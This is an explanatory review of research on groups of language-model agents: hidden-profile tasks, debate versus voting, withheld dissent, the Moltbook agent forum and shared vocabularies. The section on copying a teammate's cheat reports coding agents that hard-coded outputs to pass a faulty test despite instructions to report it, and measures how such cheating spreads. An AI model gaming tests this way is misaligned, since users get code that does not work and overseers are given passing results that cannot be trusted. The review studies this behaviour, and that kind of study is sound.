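Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 models on it. The first two rows of the table come from an initial check on three tasks.

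| Who decided | Private facts split, before discussion | Private facts split, after discussion | All facts from the start, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

Discussion helped, except with GPT-5-Nano, but groups still did much worse than single agents with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro groups did best and were right 67.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 98.1% for a single Gemini-2.5-Pro agent with all the facts. The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. The 57 tasks they kept, out of 200 generated, were ones that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share.

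To find out where groups went wrong, the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. So the agents could use each other's facts once they had them, but had failed to share them without being made to.

A lighter intervention also worked. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then the agents summarized the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 72.7%. These gains may be exaggerated. Before any change, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% on these 18 tasks, so the sample may have been unusually hard or the conditions may have differed. Either way, the near-perfect scores after full disclosure are strong evidence that the agents'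 reasoning was not the main problem.

Training can also make agents share more. Chen and colleagues rewarded small models for sharing and requesting useful ratings, then tested them on HiddenBench, which the models had not trained on. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 64.2% to 75.0%, compared with 67.3% when the reward depended only on the team's final answer. The agents also disclosed 74.3% of their private facts instead of 68.5%.

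But more sharing doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment with human groups in which a language model facilitator got members to share more information but didn't improve their final decision.

### Debate against voting

In most studies of debate between models, every agent has the same question and the same information, so messages can contribute only reasoning and answers. An experimenter can then test whether debate achieves anything that a simple vote would not.

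In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds before voting. The paper compares this final vote with a vote on the first answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
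| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the whole difference between debate and voting comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two averaged 73.2% and 73.4%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting matched or slightly beat debate on two benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent treats every answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose its current belief is equivalent to having seen α votes, a share p of them for the right answer. It then reads n answers from agents with the same belief, of which np are right on average. Its expected new belief in the right answer is

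(αp + np) / (α + n) = p

The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may move the agents toward or away from the right answer, but these movements cancel out on average.

Debate can still make the final vote worse, because it makes the agents' errors less independent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate leads all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

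The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging them, so it doesn't cover agents that can recognize a good argument. Several replies show what happens without this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves accuracy on average if agents weigh answers by a stated confidence that tracks correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which expected accuracy in the next round is higher if the current round includes a response strongly consistent with the truth than if it doesn't. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that the gain from debate depended on the answers agents proposed at the start. This fits the rival theory, since debate is less likely to help if no agent proposes the right answer.

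Choi and colleagues also tried to bias debate toward the truth. When they fixed each right answer once an agent gave it, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, but this method requires knowing the right answers. Two practical versions that steered agents toward the majority's answer reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the vote.

Model size may also matter. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better by negotiating a consensus, while models with about 8 billion did better by voting. Choi and colleagues' results come mostly from small models released in 2024, so they may understate how much debate can help now.

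### When agents keep their disagreement to themselves

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, try to reconcile the conflicting results. In their model, agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and discussion can correct a group whose majority is wrong only if the agents who disagree speak up.

Imagine a group in which nearly everyone is wrong. An agent with the right answer repeats the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer as its own with probability a. If it speaks up instead, the resulting reconsideration produces a net gain of γ right answers on average. Each round, the number of agents with the right answer is therefore multiplied by

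1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which happens when

c < γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the group can recover if agents withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models acting as a hiring panel in a hidden-profile task. Each round, an agent recommended a candidate and could share one private finding. The researchers also asked for its private recommendation in a separate call. As the model predicts, discussion helped less in groups that withheld more relative to their own threshold. The pattern held on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but not clearly on a third benchmark, which required combining facts from several documents. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

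Models that reason before answering withheld less but were still above their thresholds, because they more often adopted the majority's answer privately too. They also tended to share evidence for their own choice and leave out evidence against it. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion than the reasoning models.

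The measure of withholding counts any agent that states the majority's answer after previously giving a different one in private, so it would include an agent that had just read convincing new evidence. A follow-up experiment that set the withholding rate directly therefore shows the link between withholding and failure more clearly. Making agents always repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Preventing them from withholding increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models tested already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

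### Agreement on wording

A group's agreement doesn't show that its decision improved. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models chose short thematic labels for online comments. Each agent proposed a label, revised it over one to five rounds while reading summaries of what the others had written, and then gave a final label.

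The labels became more alike in wording and meaning. In one discussion, the first proposals included "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Gendered Representation in Mining Media", and all five models ended with "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media". Parfenova and colleagues considered this an improvement. In another discussion, the models moved from labels such as "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and "Misguided Compassion" to "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The researchers thought this final label was less nuanced.

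Both judgments are debatable, and the study had no accuracy score to settle them. It also had no groups whose members revised their labels without reading messages. Such groups would show how much of the convergence came from the models settling on similar labels by themselves.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes coding agents that strongly influenced each other without becoming more capable. They worked on problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so no correct program could pass every test. They had instructions to report such problems and not to write special code for the test inputs. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

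Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Among these, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These teams produced the cheats themselves, so the agents that saw one may also have had problems that made cheating more tempting. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied what else the agents saw. The table combines several of these experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

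| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| No teammate's work, but a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| No teammate's work and no such sentence | 6% |

The fourth row shows that one sentence in the instructions could produce much of the cheating without any message from a teammate. Teammates still had some effect. All 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

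Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see six neighbors' code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. But on a second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055 submissions. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

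Seeing a cheat helped agents pass the automated check but harmed a user who wanted correct code, so its value depends on whose payoff counts. Some agents cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance, so they didn't need a teammate to show them how. The record mainly changed what they chose to do. The shared cheating wasn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because a cheat passes the faulty test whatever the other agents do.

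Other messages in the same experiments did help. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

### What a claim of collective ability needs

A group of agents usually uses more computation than one agent and may have more information. To claim that working together made the group more capable, researchers need comparisons that rule out simpler explanations.

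| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the group's information and the same total computation | The group had more to work with |
| The same agents voting without messages | Independent errors canceled out |
| The group's best member alone | One strong agent did most of the work |
| The same group with several prompts | The result depends on one form of words |

Groups that exchange messages often lose their apparent advantage when the alternative gets the same amount of computation. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. But they did no better than a vote among nine independent answers, which used the same budget, and on one benchmark the vote scored 2.3 points higher. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026)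 gave single agents and five kinds of multi-agent system the same number of thinking tokens. The single agents did at least as well unless the researchers interfered enough with their ability to use their context.

Matching the best member is a demanding standard when agents differ in expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they were told who the expert was, because they compromised between opinions instead of relying on the expert.

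In hidden-profile tasks, a group that beats the vote has probably pooled some of its information. If it beats a single agent with all the facts, it has also gained something from working together. The HiddenBench groups generally improved through discussion, but none of the 15 models did as well in a group as it did alone with all the facts.

These failures don't establish the limits of what the groups could do, because the results depend heavily on the prompt. In HiddenBench, agents weren't told that their information differed. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 20.0% with a cooperative prompt, 36.7% when the prompt mentioned the difference, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Prompts had similarly large effects on synergy in Riedl's guessing game. The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. Telling one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to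 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Other details of the setup matter. GPT-4.1 groups did better with 15 rounds of discussion than with 5 or 20. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% on HiddenBench before any extra training, about twice the original average of 30.1% across 15 models. The study used a fixed speaking order, let the model reason before its final answer, and scored the majority vote, any of which could have contributed to the higher score. A task may also require more communication than the rules allow. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that splits data among agents, addresses this by grouping tasks by the minimum communication needed to solve them.

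A population that scores well against fair baselines can do the task under at least one set of conditions. A low score may be due to the conditions tested, so to conclude that a population can't do the task, researchers need to see it fail with different prompts, models and discussion rules, including some designed to help. However, the more the rules tell agents what to share and when, the more any success is due to the rules.

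## Do agents on Moltbook influence one another?

Moltbook launched in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, reply to comments and vote. Their owners are only supposed to watch. No experimenter sets a task or sorts the agents into groups, but the platform does send them instructions.

### How agents join and where the platform stands

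The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file that describes what an agent can do there. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), registration takes a single request to the server, after which a person confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

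The skill file contains instructions for the agent to add a step to its schedule, in which it fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows it. The file is a checklist with steps such as looking at the feed and optionally commenting or posting. Agents fetched it every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from February 5. Moltbook can therefore give most of its agents new instructions within hours by editing this one file.

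By October 6, 2026, agents had written 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026). About 185,000 agents had posted or commented at least once. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. In early October, agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

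### Replies without much exchange

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and concluded that the site has the form of a social network without its function. In 85.6% of threads with at least one comment, no comment received a reply. In 91.4% of these threads, the post's author never commented. A classifier found no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and it found disagreement in only 0.01%.

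This is roughly what a population would produce if its members only imitated forum talk, but some of the figures make the lack of exchange look greater than it is. A thread with one comment is always flat, and the median thread had only two commenters. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were flat, although replies rarely went more than a few levels deep.

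Authors may also not have returned to their posts because the checklist had no step for checking replies until about March 1, so many probably never saw the comments.

The classifier looked for support, conflict and rephrasing, so a question or a thank-you could count as having no link to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and describe most comments as unrelated to the post in content, noting that a comment and its post shared only 3.2% of their combined vocabulary. But this measure is low whenever two texts differ greatly in length. A ten-word comment that took every word from a post with 150 different words would score only 6.7%.

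Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. This speed shows that the comments were automated, but not that the agents ignored the posts, because a language model can read a post and answer it in seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere, but they consider 55 seconds too fast for reading and composing, which would be true of a person.

The same classifier found a supporting link in 34.2% of cases. Many of these comments probably depended on the post, which is a weak form of positive listening. But any language model with a post in its context can write a fitting reply. A more informative test is whether the exchange changes what an agent does later.

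### Tests of whether agents adapt

Ming Li and colleagues tested this with data up to February 8. They converted posts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and tracked how the meaning of each agent's posts shifted over time.

For the effect of feedback, they divided an agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. Within each group, they averaged the embeddings of the 30% of posts with the best scores (high) and the 30% with the worst (low). They then measured whether the next ten posts moved toward the successful ones and away from the unsuccessful ones:

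progress = [d(next, low) − d(current, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(current, high)]

where d is the distance between two averages. A positive value means that the agent moved in the direction the votes favored. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. Real and shuffled scores gave almost the same distribution, centered near zero, both for meaning and for short word sequences.

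Their test of partners compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on another agent's post with its 20 posts afterwards:

influence = similarity(posts after, target post) − similarity(posts before, target post)

The baseline was the same calculation for random same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on. Again, both distributions were centered on zero and largely overlapped.

These comparisons are well chosen, and they are evidence against any large, lasting effect on what agents post about. They are less informative about small effects, because Li and colleagues plot the results without giving effect sizes. The dataset contains about six comments for every post, so an agent that writes 20 posts might write more than 100 comments in the same period. Averaging could easily hide the effect of any one exchange.

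The partner test could also miss influence because of when agents comment. Suppose an agent comments on a post about gardening because it has been writing about gardening all week. If its interest then fades, its later posts will become less similar to that post, which could cancel out a real effect of the exchange. The baseline can't correct for this because it uses random posts from the same day, which weren't selected by the agent's interest at the time.

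A null result in the feedback test could mean that the agents saw their scores and didn't adapt, or that most of them never looked. The checklist didn't begin to direct agents to activity on their own posts until three weeks after the data end.

The researchers also intervened by publishing 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The lack of comments is weak evidence that agents had no shared idea of who mattered, since 59.6% of posts in the larger dataset collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues had no comments either. It is better evidence that only one of the 15 posts with comments received valid recommendations.

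### Evidence that agents respond to one another

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *MoltNet*, which analyzed the activity of 148,000 agents in the platform's first month. They report that agents follow community norms, respond to rewards and spread conflict.

Their best evidence concerns mbc-20, a system for trading tokens that started on Moltbook. Agents "mint" tokens by posting a fixed piece of code, and these posts made up 57.2% of the dataset. In submolts about other subjects, the researchers found 886 distinct posts that discussed the system in ordinary language, including 305 complaints. One read "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the code.

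Because mbc-20 began on Moltbook, the models probably didn't learn about it in training. The complaints therefore suggest that some agents' posts changed what others wrote, unless owners wrote or prompted the complaints. Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement, but they didn't test whether a complaint made anyone post less code.

The evidence for community norms is weaker. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts in each of 189 submolts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 of the submolts, the model judged that at least one group did. But a recurring format could also come from one owner's script or from a common instruction. The researchers checked the model's reliability on mbc-20 posts, which a simple text search can identify, so the check is little evidence that the model can judge subtler norms reliably.

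To test whether agents respond to rewards, the researchers calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share averaged about 60% for agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, and about 35% for agents with little karma. They interpret a share above 50% as a response to the reward.

But 50% isn't what chance would produce. If the most upvoted of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share is

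(n − 1) / 2n

This is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Much of the difference between popular and unpopular agents could therefore come from how often they post. Chance alone doesn't explain the 60%, but timing might. If posts attracted more votes during the busy launch, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to come early, leaving more time for other posts.

After an agent's most upvoted post, its posts also matched its stated persona less, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. But a separate analysis of posts and comments, which didn't consider votes, found that similarity to the persona also fell over an agent's first week. Agents may simply introduce themselves first and then move on to other subjects. A fairer test would compare agents that had just received many votes with agents of similar age and activity that hadn't.

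Comments were hostile 13.7% of the time under hostile posts and 3.6% of the time under other posts. Later comments were hostile 25.9% of the time when the first comment was hostile and 11.1% of the time when it was not. Some of the link between posts and comments is probably influence, because commenters normally have the post in their context. The link between comments is harder to interpret, since a divisive post can provoke hostile comments from several agents that never read each other's.

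*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026), which uses data up to May, found a modest link between negative sentiment in posts or comments and negative sentiment in their replies. Replies to negative posts or comments were negative 29.7% of the time, compared with 19.6% for comments overall. Negative posts also attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones.

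On Moltbook, 53.4% of replies to negative messages were neutral, almost the same as the neutral share of all comments (53.8%). Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude from these replies that agents neutralize negativity, but the agents may have been writing their usual share of neutral comments.

### Why resemblance to human forums isn't enough

De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook shares several statistical patterns with human platforms. A few posts receive a large share of the comments, and the rate of new comments falls roughly in proportion to a post's age. These patterns persisted for months, so they weren't just products of the launch.

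The researchers suggest that these patterns arise because agents follow majorities and favor popular content, but the feed alone could also produce similar patterns. If every agent commented on whatever was at the top of a feed that favors new and highly rated posts, comments would concentrate on a few posts and then decline as those posts moved down the page. This would happen even if no agent's comment changed what another agent wrote.

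One of the researchers' results shows how different processes can produce the same statistic. On Moltbook, as on Reddit and Twitter, deeper discussions tend to be narrower after adjusting for size. This is also typical of a random branching process in which depth and width both grow with the square root of the number of comments. When a discussion becomes four times as large, this process makes it twice as deep and twice as wide, whereas on Moltbook it becomes only about 1.15 times as deep but 4.6 times as wide. Even so, the size-adjusted relationship between depth and width on Moltbook is close to the one the branching process would produce.

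Agents differ most clearly from humans in how they vote. On Reddit, a discussion ten times as large has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this difference to the checklist, which originally included a step for commenting but none for upvoting. This can't be the whole explanation, because the checklist has mentioned upvoting since about March and the difference lasted for months afterwards.

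Reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run in both directions, might be a better measure of real exchange. Published figures are low but differ by a factor of three.

| Study | Period covered | Comments collected | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning Li | 14 days | 0.4 million | 1.09% |
| Feng and colleagues | 33 days | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

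Ning Li's dataset contains only 11.6% of the comments from its period, and missing comments lower measured reciprocity because a link counts as mutual only if the data include a comment in each direction. If true reciprocity were 3.3% and each link had an independent one-in-three chance of appearing in the data, measured reciprocity would be 1.1%. Longer periods also give agents more time to return a comment.

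Comparisons with people need similar care, because the 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter refers to users who follow each other, not users who comment on each other's posts. Reciprocity can also arise without any relationship, because two agents that comment on nearly everything will eventually comment on each other's posts.

### Can posting rhythm identify human control?

If owners wrote or prompted many of the posts, influence between accounts might be influence between people. Ning Li's test for human prompting assumes that an agent left to its schedule posts at regular intervals. It uses the coefficient of variation (CoV):

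CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The classification required at least five posts per author, which excluded 82% of authors.

Agents can fail this test without any human involvement. The table shows some fully automatic agents.

| Behavior | CoV | Classification |
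|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for a week, apart from one 44-hour outage | 1.24 | Human-influenced |

The last two cases matter because both events happened during the 14 days that Li studied. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in early February. Two days after it returned, the new checklist shortened the interval from a few hours to 30 minutes. Unless the calculation corrects for these events, it will overestimate human influence.

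Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of automated scripts. Of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, typically with bursts of activity only seconds or minutes apart, which they considered too fast for a person. Irregularity alone therefore can't distinguish a person from a script.

Li used the outage to validate the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, which Li took to mean that human-operated agents returned first. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% over the next few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before their owners did. These explanations can't both be right. Since every agent needed its owner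 to log in again, the order of return may show only which owners noticed first.

The classification also changed between versions of the study. In Li's first version, 26.5% of agents looked autonomous and 36.8% looked human-influenced. Five days later, the figures were 15.3% and 54.8%. The first version also found that irregular agents had more promotional content and more throwaway owner accounts, but neither link was significant with more data and a revised measure.

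Li traced six widely reported phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Only four of the six originators had a timing classification. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, there is a 51% chance that four randomly chosen agents would include no autonomous ones, so Li's finding is almost no evidence that people started the trends. The security breach is a better reason for caution because it let anyone post as any agent.

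### What changed when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's files to find six changes in the agents' instructions and compared the agents' behavior before and after each one. Such natural experiments can show whether a pattern came from a shared instruction rather than from contact between agents.

The largest drop in daily posts, from 33,868 to 17,616, followed a redesign of the checklist around March 1. The new checklist included an instruction not to post just because it had been a while. It also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part hardly changed (13.1% before, 12.7% after).

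The researchers conclude that firm limits and explicit checklist steps change behavior, while general advice does not. The March result only partly supports this, because agents apparently ignored the checklist's top priority. However, the data cover only four days after the comparison date. That date was also a few days after the estimated change, so some of the "before" period may have included agents that already had the new instructions.

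Another case shows why these comparisons need a control group. On February 14, the skill file began to forbid cryptocurrency promotion in Moltbook's largest submolt, m/general. Over the following week, such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the submolt's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts also fell by about 79%. Most of the drop would probably have happened without the new rule, since the previous week included an exceptional surge in posting.

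A limit on new agents appeared even more effective. From February 8, agents could make no more than three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell by 88%. But nearly three times as many agents joined in the week after the change as in the week before, and many may have come only to mint tokens. It would be better to compare the same agents just before and just after their 24-hour limit expired.

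Moltbook could have made all these tests much stronger by giving each new file to a random half of the agents first. The other half would have shown what happened without the change.

### Why logs rarely identify influence

Agents that interact may be alike because they influenced each other, or they may interact because they were already alike. The second possibility, called homophily, can produce a strong association between interaction and similarity without any influence.

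Suppose half of all agents are programmers, who write about code in 80% of their posts, and half are philosophers, who write about it in 20%. Agents choose a partner from their own group 90% of the time, and no agent's writing affects another's. If one agent's latest post is about code, its partner's latest post will be too 64% of the time. If the first agent's post is about something else, its partner's will be about code 36% of the time. An observer who didn't know about the two groups could easily mistake this difference for influence.

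Homophily by topic may be weaker on Moltbook than on human forums. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the larger submolts covered nearly every topic, and Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with few votes. But agents can be alike in other ways, such as when they wake up, how long their posts are or which products they promote.

Common causes are a more serious problem. A news story can make hundreds of agents post about the same subject within an hour, and a new checklist can make them all change their habits on the same day. Knowing who posted first doesn't solve this, because an agent that wakes at ten may seem to follow one that woke at nine when both are reacting to the same event. Agents may also share an owner. Nearly every X account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined had only one agent, but one person can have many X accounts.

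Many agents probably also run on the same model, so they may give similar answers to a post without seeing each other's comments, as two copies of a model did when their messages never reached each other. A researcher could try to adjust for the model, but only 1.5% of agents name theirs in their profiles.

### A randomized feed

An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly deciding which agents see a post. Moltbook controls the feed, so it could run one as follows:

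1. Choose a set of new posts, each with a feature that is easy to recognize later, such as an unusual claim or a recommendation of a particular tool.
2. When an agent requests its feed, randomly include either the chosen post or a substitute of similar age, length and score. Keep giving that agent the same version.
3. Record exactly what the server sent.
4. Over the next few days, check whether the feature appears in the agent's posts in other threads, or whether the agent uses the recommended tool. Direct replies don't count, since any model can reply to a text in front of it.
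5. Compare all agents in the two groups, including those that never commented on the post.

The effect of the post is then

effect = p(feature | chosen post in feed) − p(feature | substitute in feed)

With enough agents, random assignment makes the two groups similar in their models, owners, interests and exposure to the news, even if nobody has measured these. Comparing the groups is then like replacing a message while holding the situation fixed, except that the situation is the same only on average.

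Agents in the substitute group might still learn about the post from others, which would make the effect look smaller. The experimenter could reduce this by assigning whole submolts, or all of an owner's agents, to the same version. Moltbook's active population has also become small. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% in how often a feature appears would take about 7,700 agents in each group (with 80% power at the 5% level). Fewer agents than that are now active in a week, so the experiment would have to run longer or combine results from many posts.

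Researchers outside the company can't change the feed, but they can randomize their own actions. In 2013, Muchnik and others did this on a platform for humans and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to people or bots. The awards encouraged users to communicate directly, but the researchers concluded that people may be fairly resistant to such simple influence. On Moltbook, researchers could comment on a random half of a set of new posts and compare what the agents who received comments wrote next with what the other agents wrote.

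Such an experiment would measure the effect of sending a comment, which could be zero because the recipient never read it. Public Moltbook data do not show what agents read. The wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied is unusual in that its record shows what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

The public data also leave out agents' private instructions and memories. A randomized experiment can measure an average effect without them, but they would help explain why some agents respond and others don't. With them, researchers could also restore an agent to its state just before it read a post and run it again with a different post.

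## Do agents take up words that other agents coined?

An invented term is easier to trace than a topic or a tone. Many agents may write about the same news story without reading each other, but few would independently come up with a term like "cold hands", which agents in one simulated town used for outside reviewers.

Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and Moltbook. In every setting, agents coined many names but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name the more they had been exposed to it, and adoption peaked near the coiner. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names caught on more often. Names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals.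 When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of naming followed.

### Coinage, adoption and exposure

Researchers first have to decide which names are new. A search for unknown spellings easily finds invented words, but it would miss a name made of ordinary words, such as "cold hands". Researchers also have to check the agents' instructions, their tools and what the same model writes before it interacts with anyone, because a name that appears in any of these may not be the agent's own.

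Measuring adoption also requires deciding which uses of a name count, because an agent may use a name just to ask what it means. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, had agents talk in groups of four and then interviewed them, counting a name as shared if at least two agents in a group gave the same label. For the weakest models, that label was often a descriptive phrase, as in 7 of the 15 cases from EXAONE 3.5 7.8B. Counting only single words lowered some models' success rates much more than others'.

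In groups that mixed four models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 shared names. The agent that proposed the shared name spoke first in only 8 sessions, so speaking first doesn't fully explain why the groups adopted these two models' names.

Studies usually measure exposure as what an agent could have read, since few logs record what it did read. On a public wiki, De Marzo and colleagues counted how often each form of a word already appeared on the page where an agent was writing, and how often it appeared in the last 30 uses by others across the wiki. They compared these counts only with the form the agent chose when it first used the word, so that its own habits wouldn't affect the result. When the most common form on the page differed from the most common form in the recent uses, agents chose the page's form 72% of the time.

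Agents that see a new word can be more likely to use it even if seeing it didn't influence them. Agents working on the same project read the same messages, but they also have the same things to name. This could partly explain why adoption peaks near the coiner. A useful baseline is how often agents produce the name without having seen it.

Random copying can produce a few very popular username pieces and many rare ones, so popularity does not show that a piece was better than the rest. De Marzo and colleagues simulated how agents on the wiki built usernames from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". Each simulated agent combined three pieces, inventing a new one 7% of the time and otherwise copying at random from the last 30 names. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, and the most popular appeared in 477 names. On the real wiki, the figures were 256 and 432.

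The advantage of shorter names is harder to explain by random copying, which ignores length. Agents may prefer names that are quick to write. But two agents are also more likely to invent the same short name independently than the same long one, and this could look like adoption in a log.

Tool names are weaker evidence of uptake than names for proposals. In Baronchelli (2026), *Neuralese in plain English*, an account of the same research, agents in the towns could build a tool and propose it to the others. If the town voted to register the tool, any agent could call it by name. Agents built 50 such tools, and 29 of them were used by at least eight of their town's ten agents. The tools were widely used, but an agent presumably has to use a tool's registered name, whatever name it expects other agents to use. Agents could have described a proposal in other words.

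### Labels for identical objects

In follow-up experiments, Price and colleagues had groups of ten agents play a guessing game about six featureless objects. Agents running on Qwen called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about color.

The researchers then ran 20 new populations and compared the agents' labels over the final 20 rounds. Two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with only 16% for agents from different populations. A match rate of 63% is a strong but incomplete consensus, since 62% of pairs would match if eight of ten agents used one word and the other two each used a word of their own.

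Because the objects were interchangeable, a simple comparison could have exaggerated the difference between populations. Suppose one population calls the first object "red" and the second "green", and another does the reverse. Their names for each object never match, even though they use the same two words. The researchers therefore paired up the objects across populations in whatever way gave the most agreement. In this example, that would raise agreement from 0 to 100%. In the experiment, agreement was still only 16%, so the populations had mostly settled on different words.

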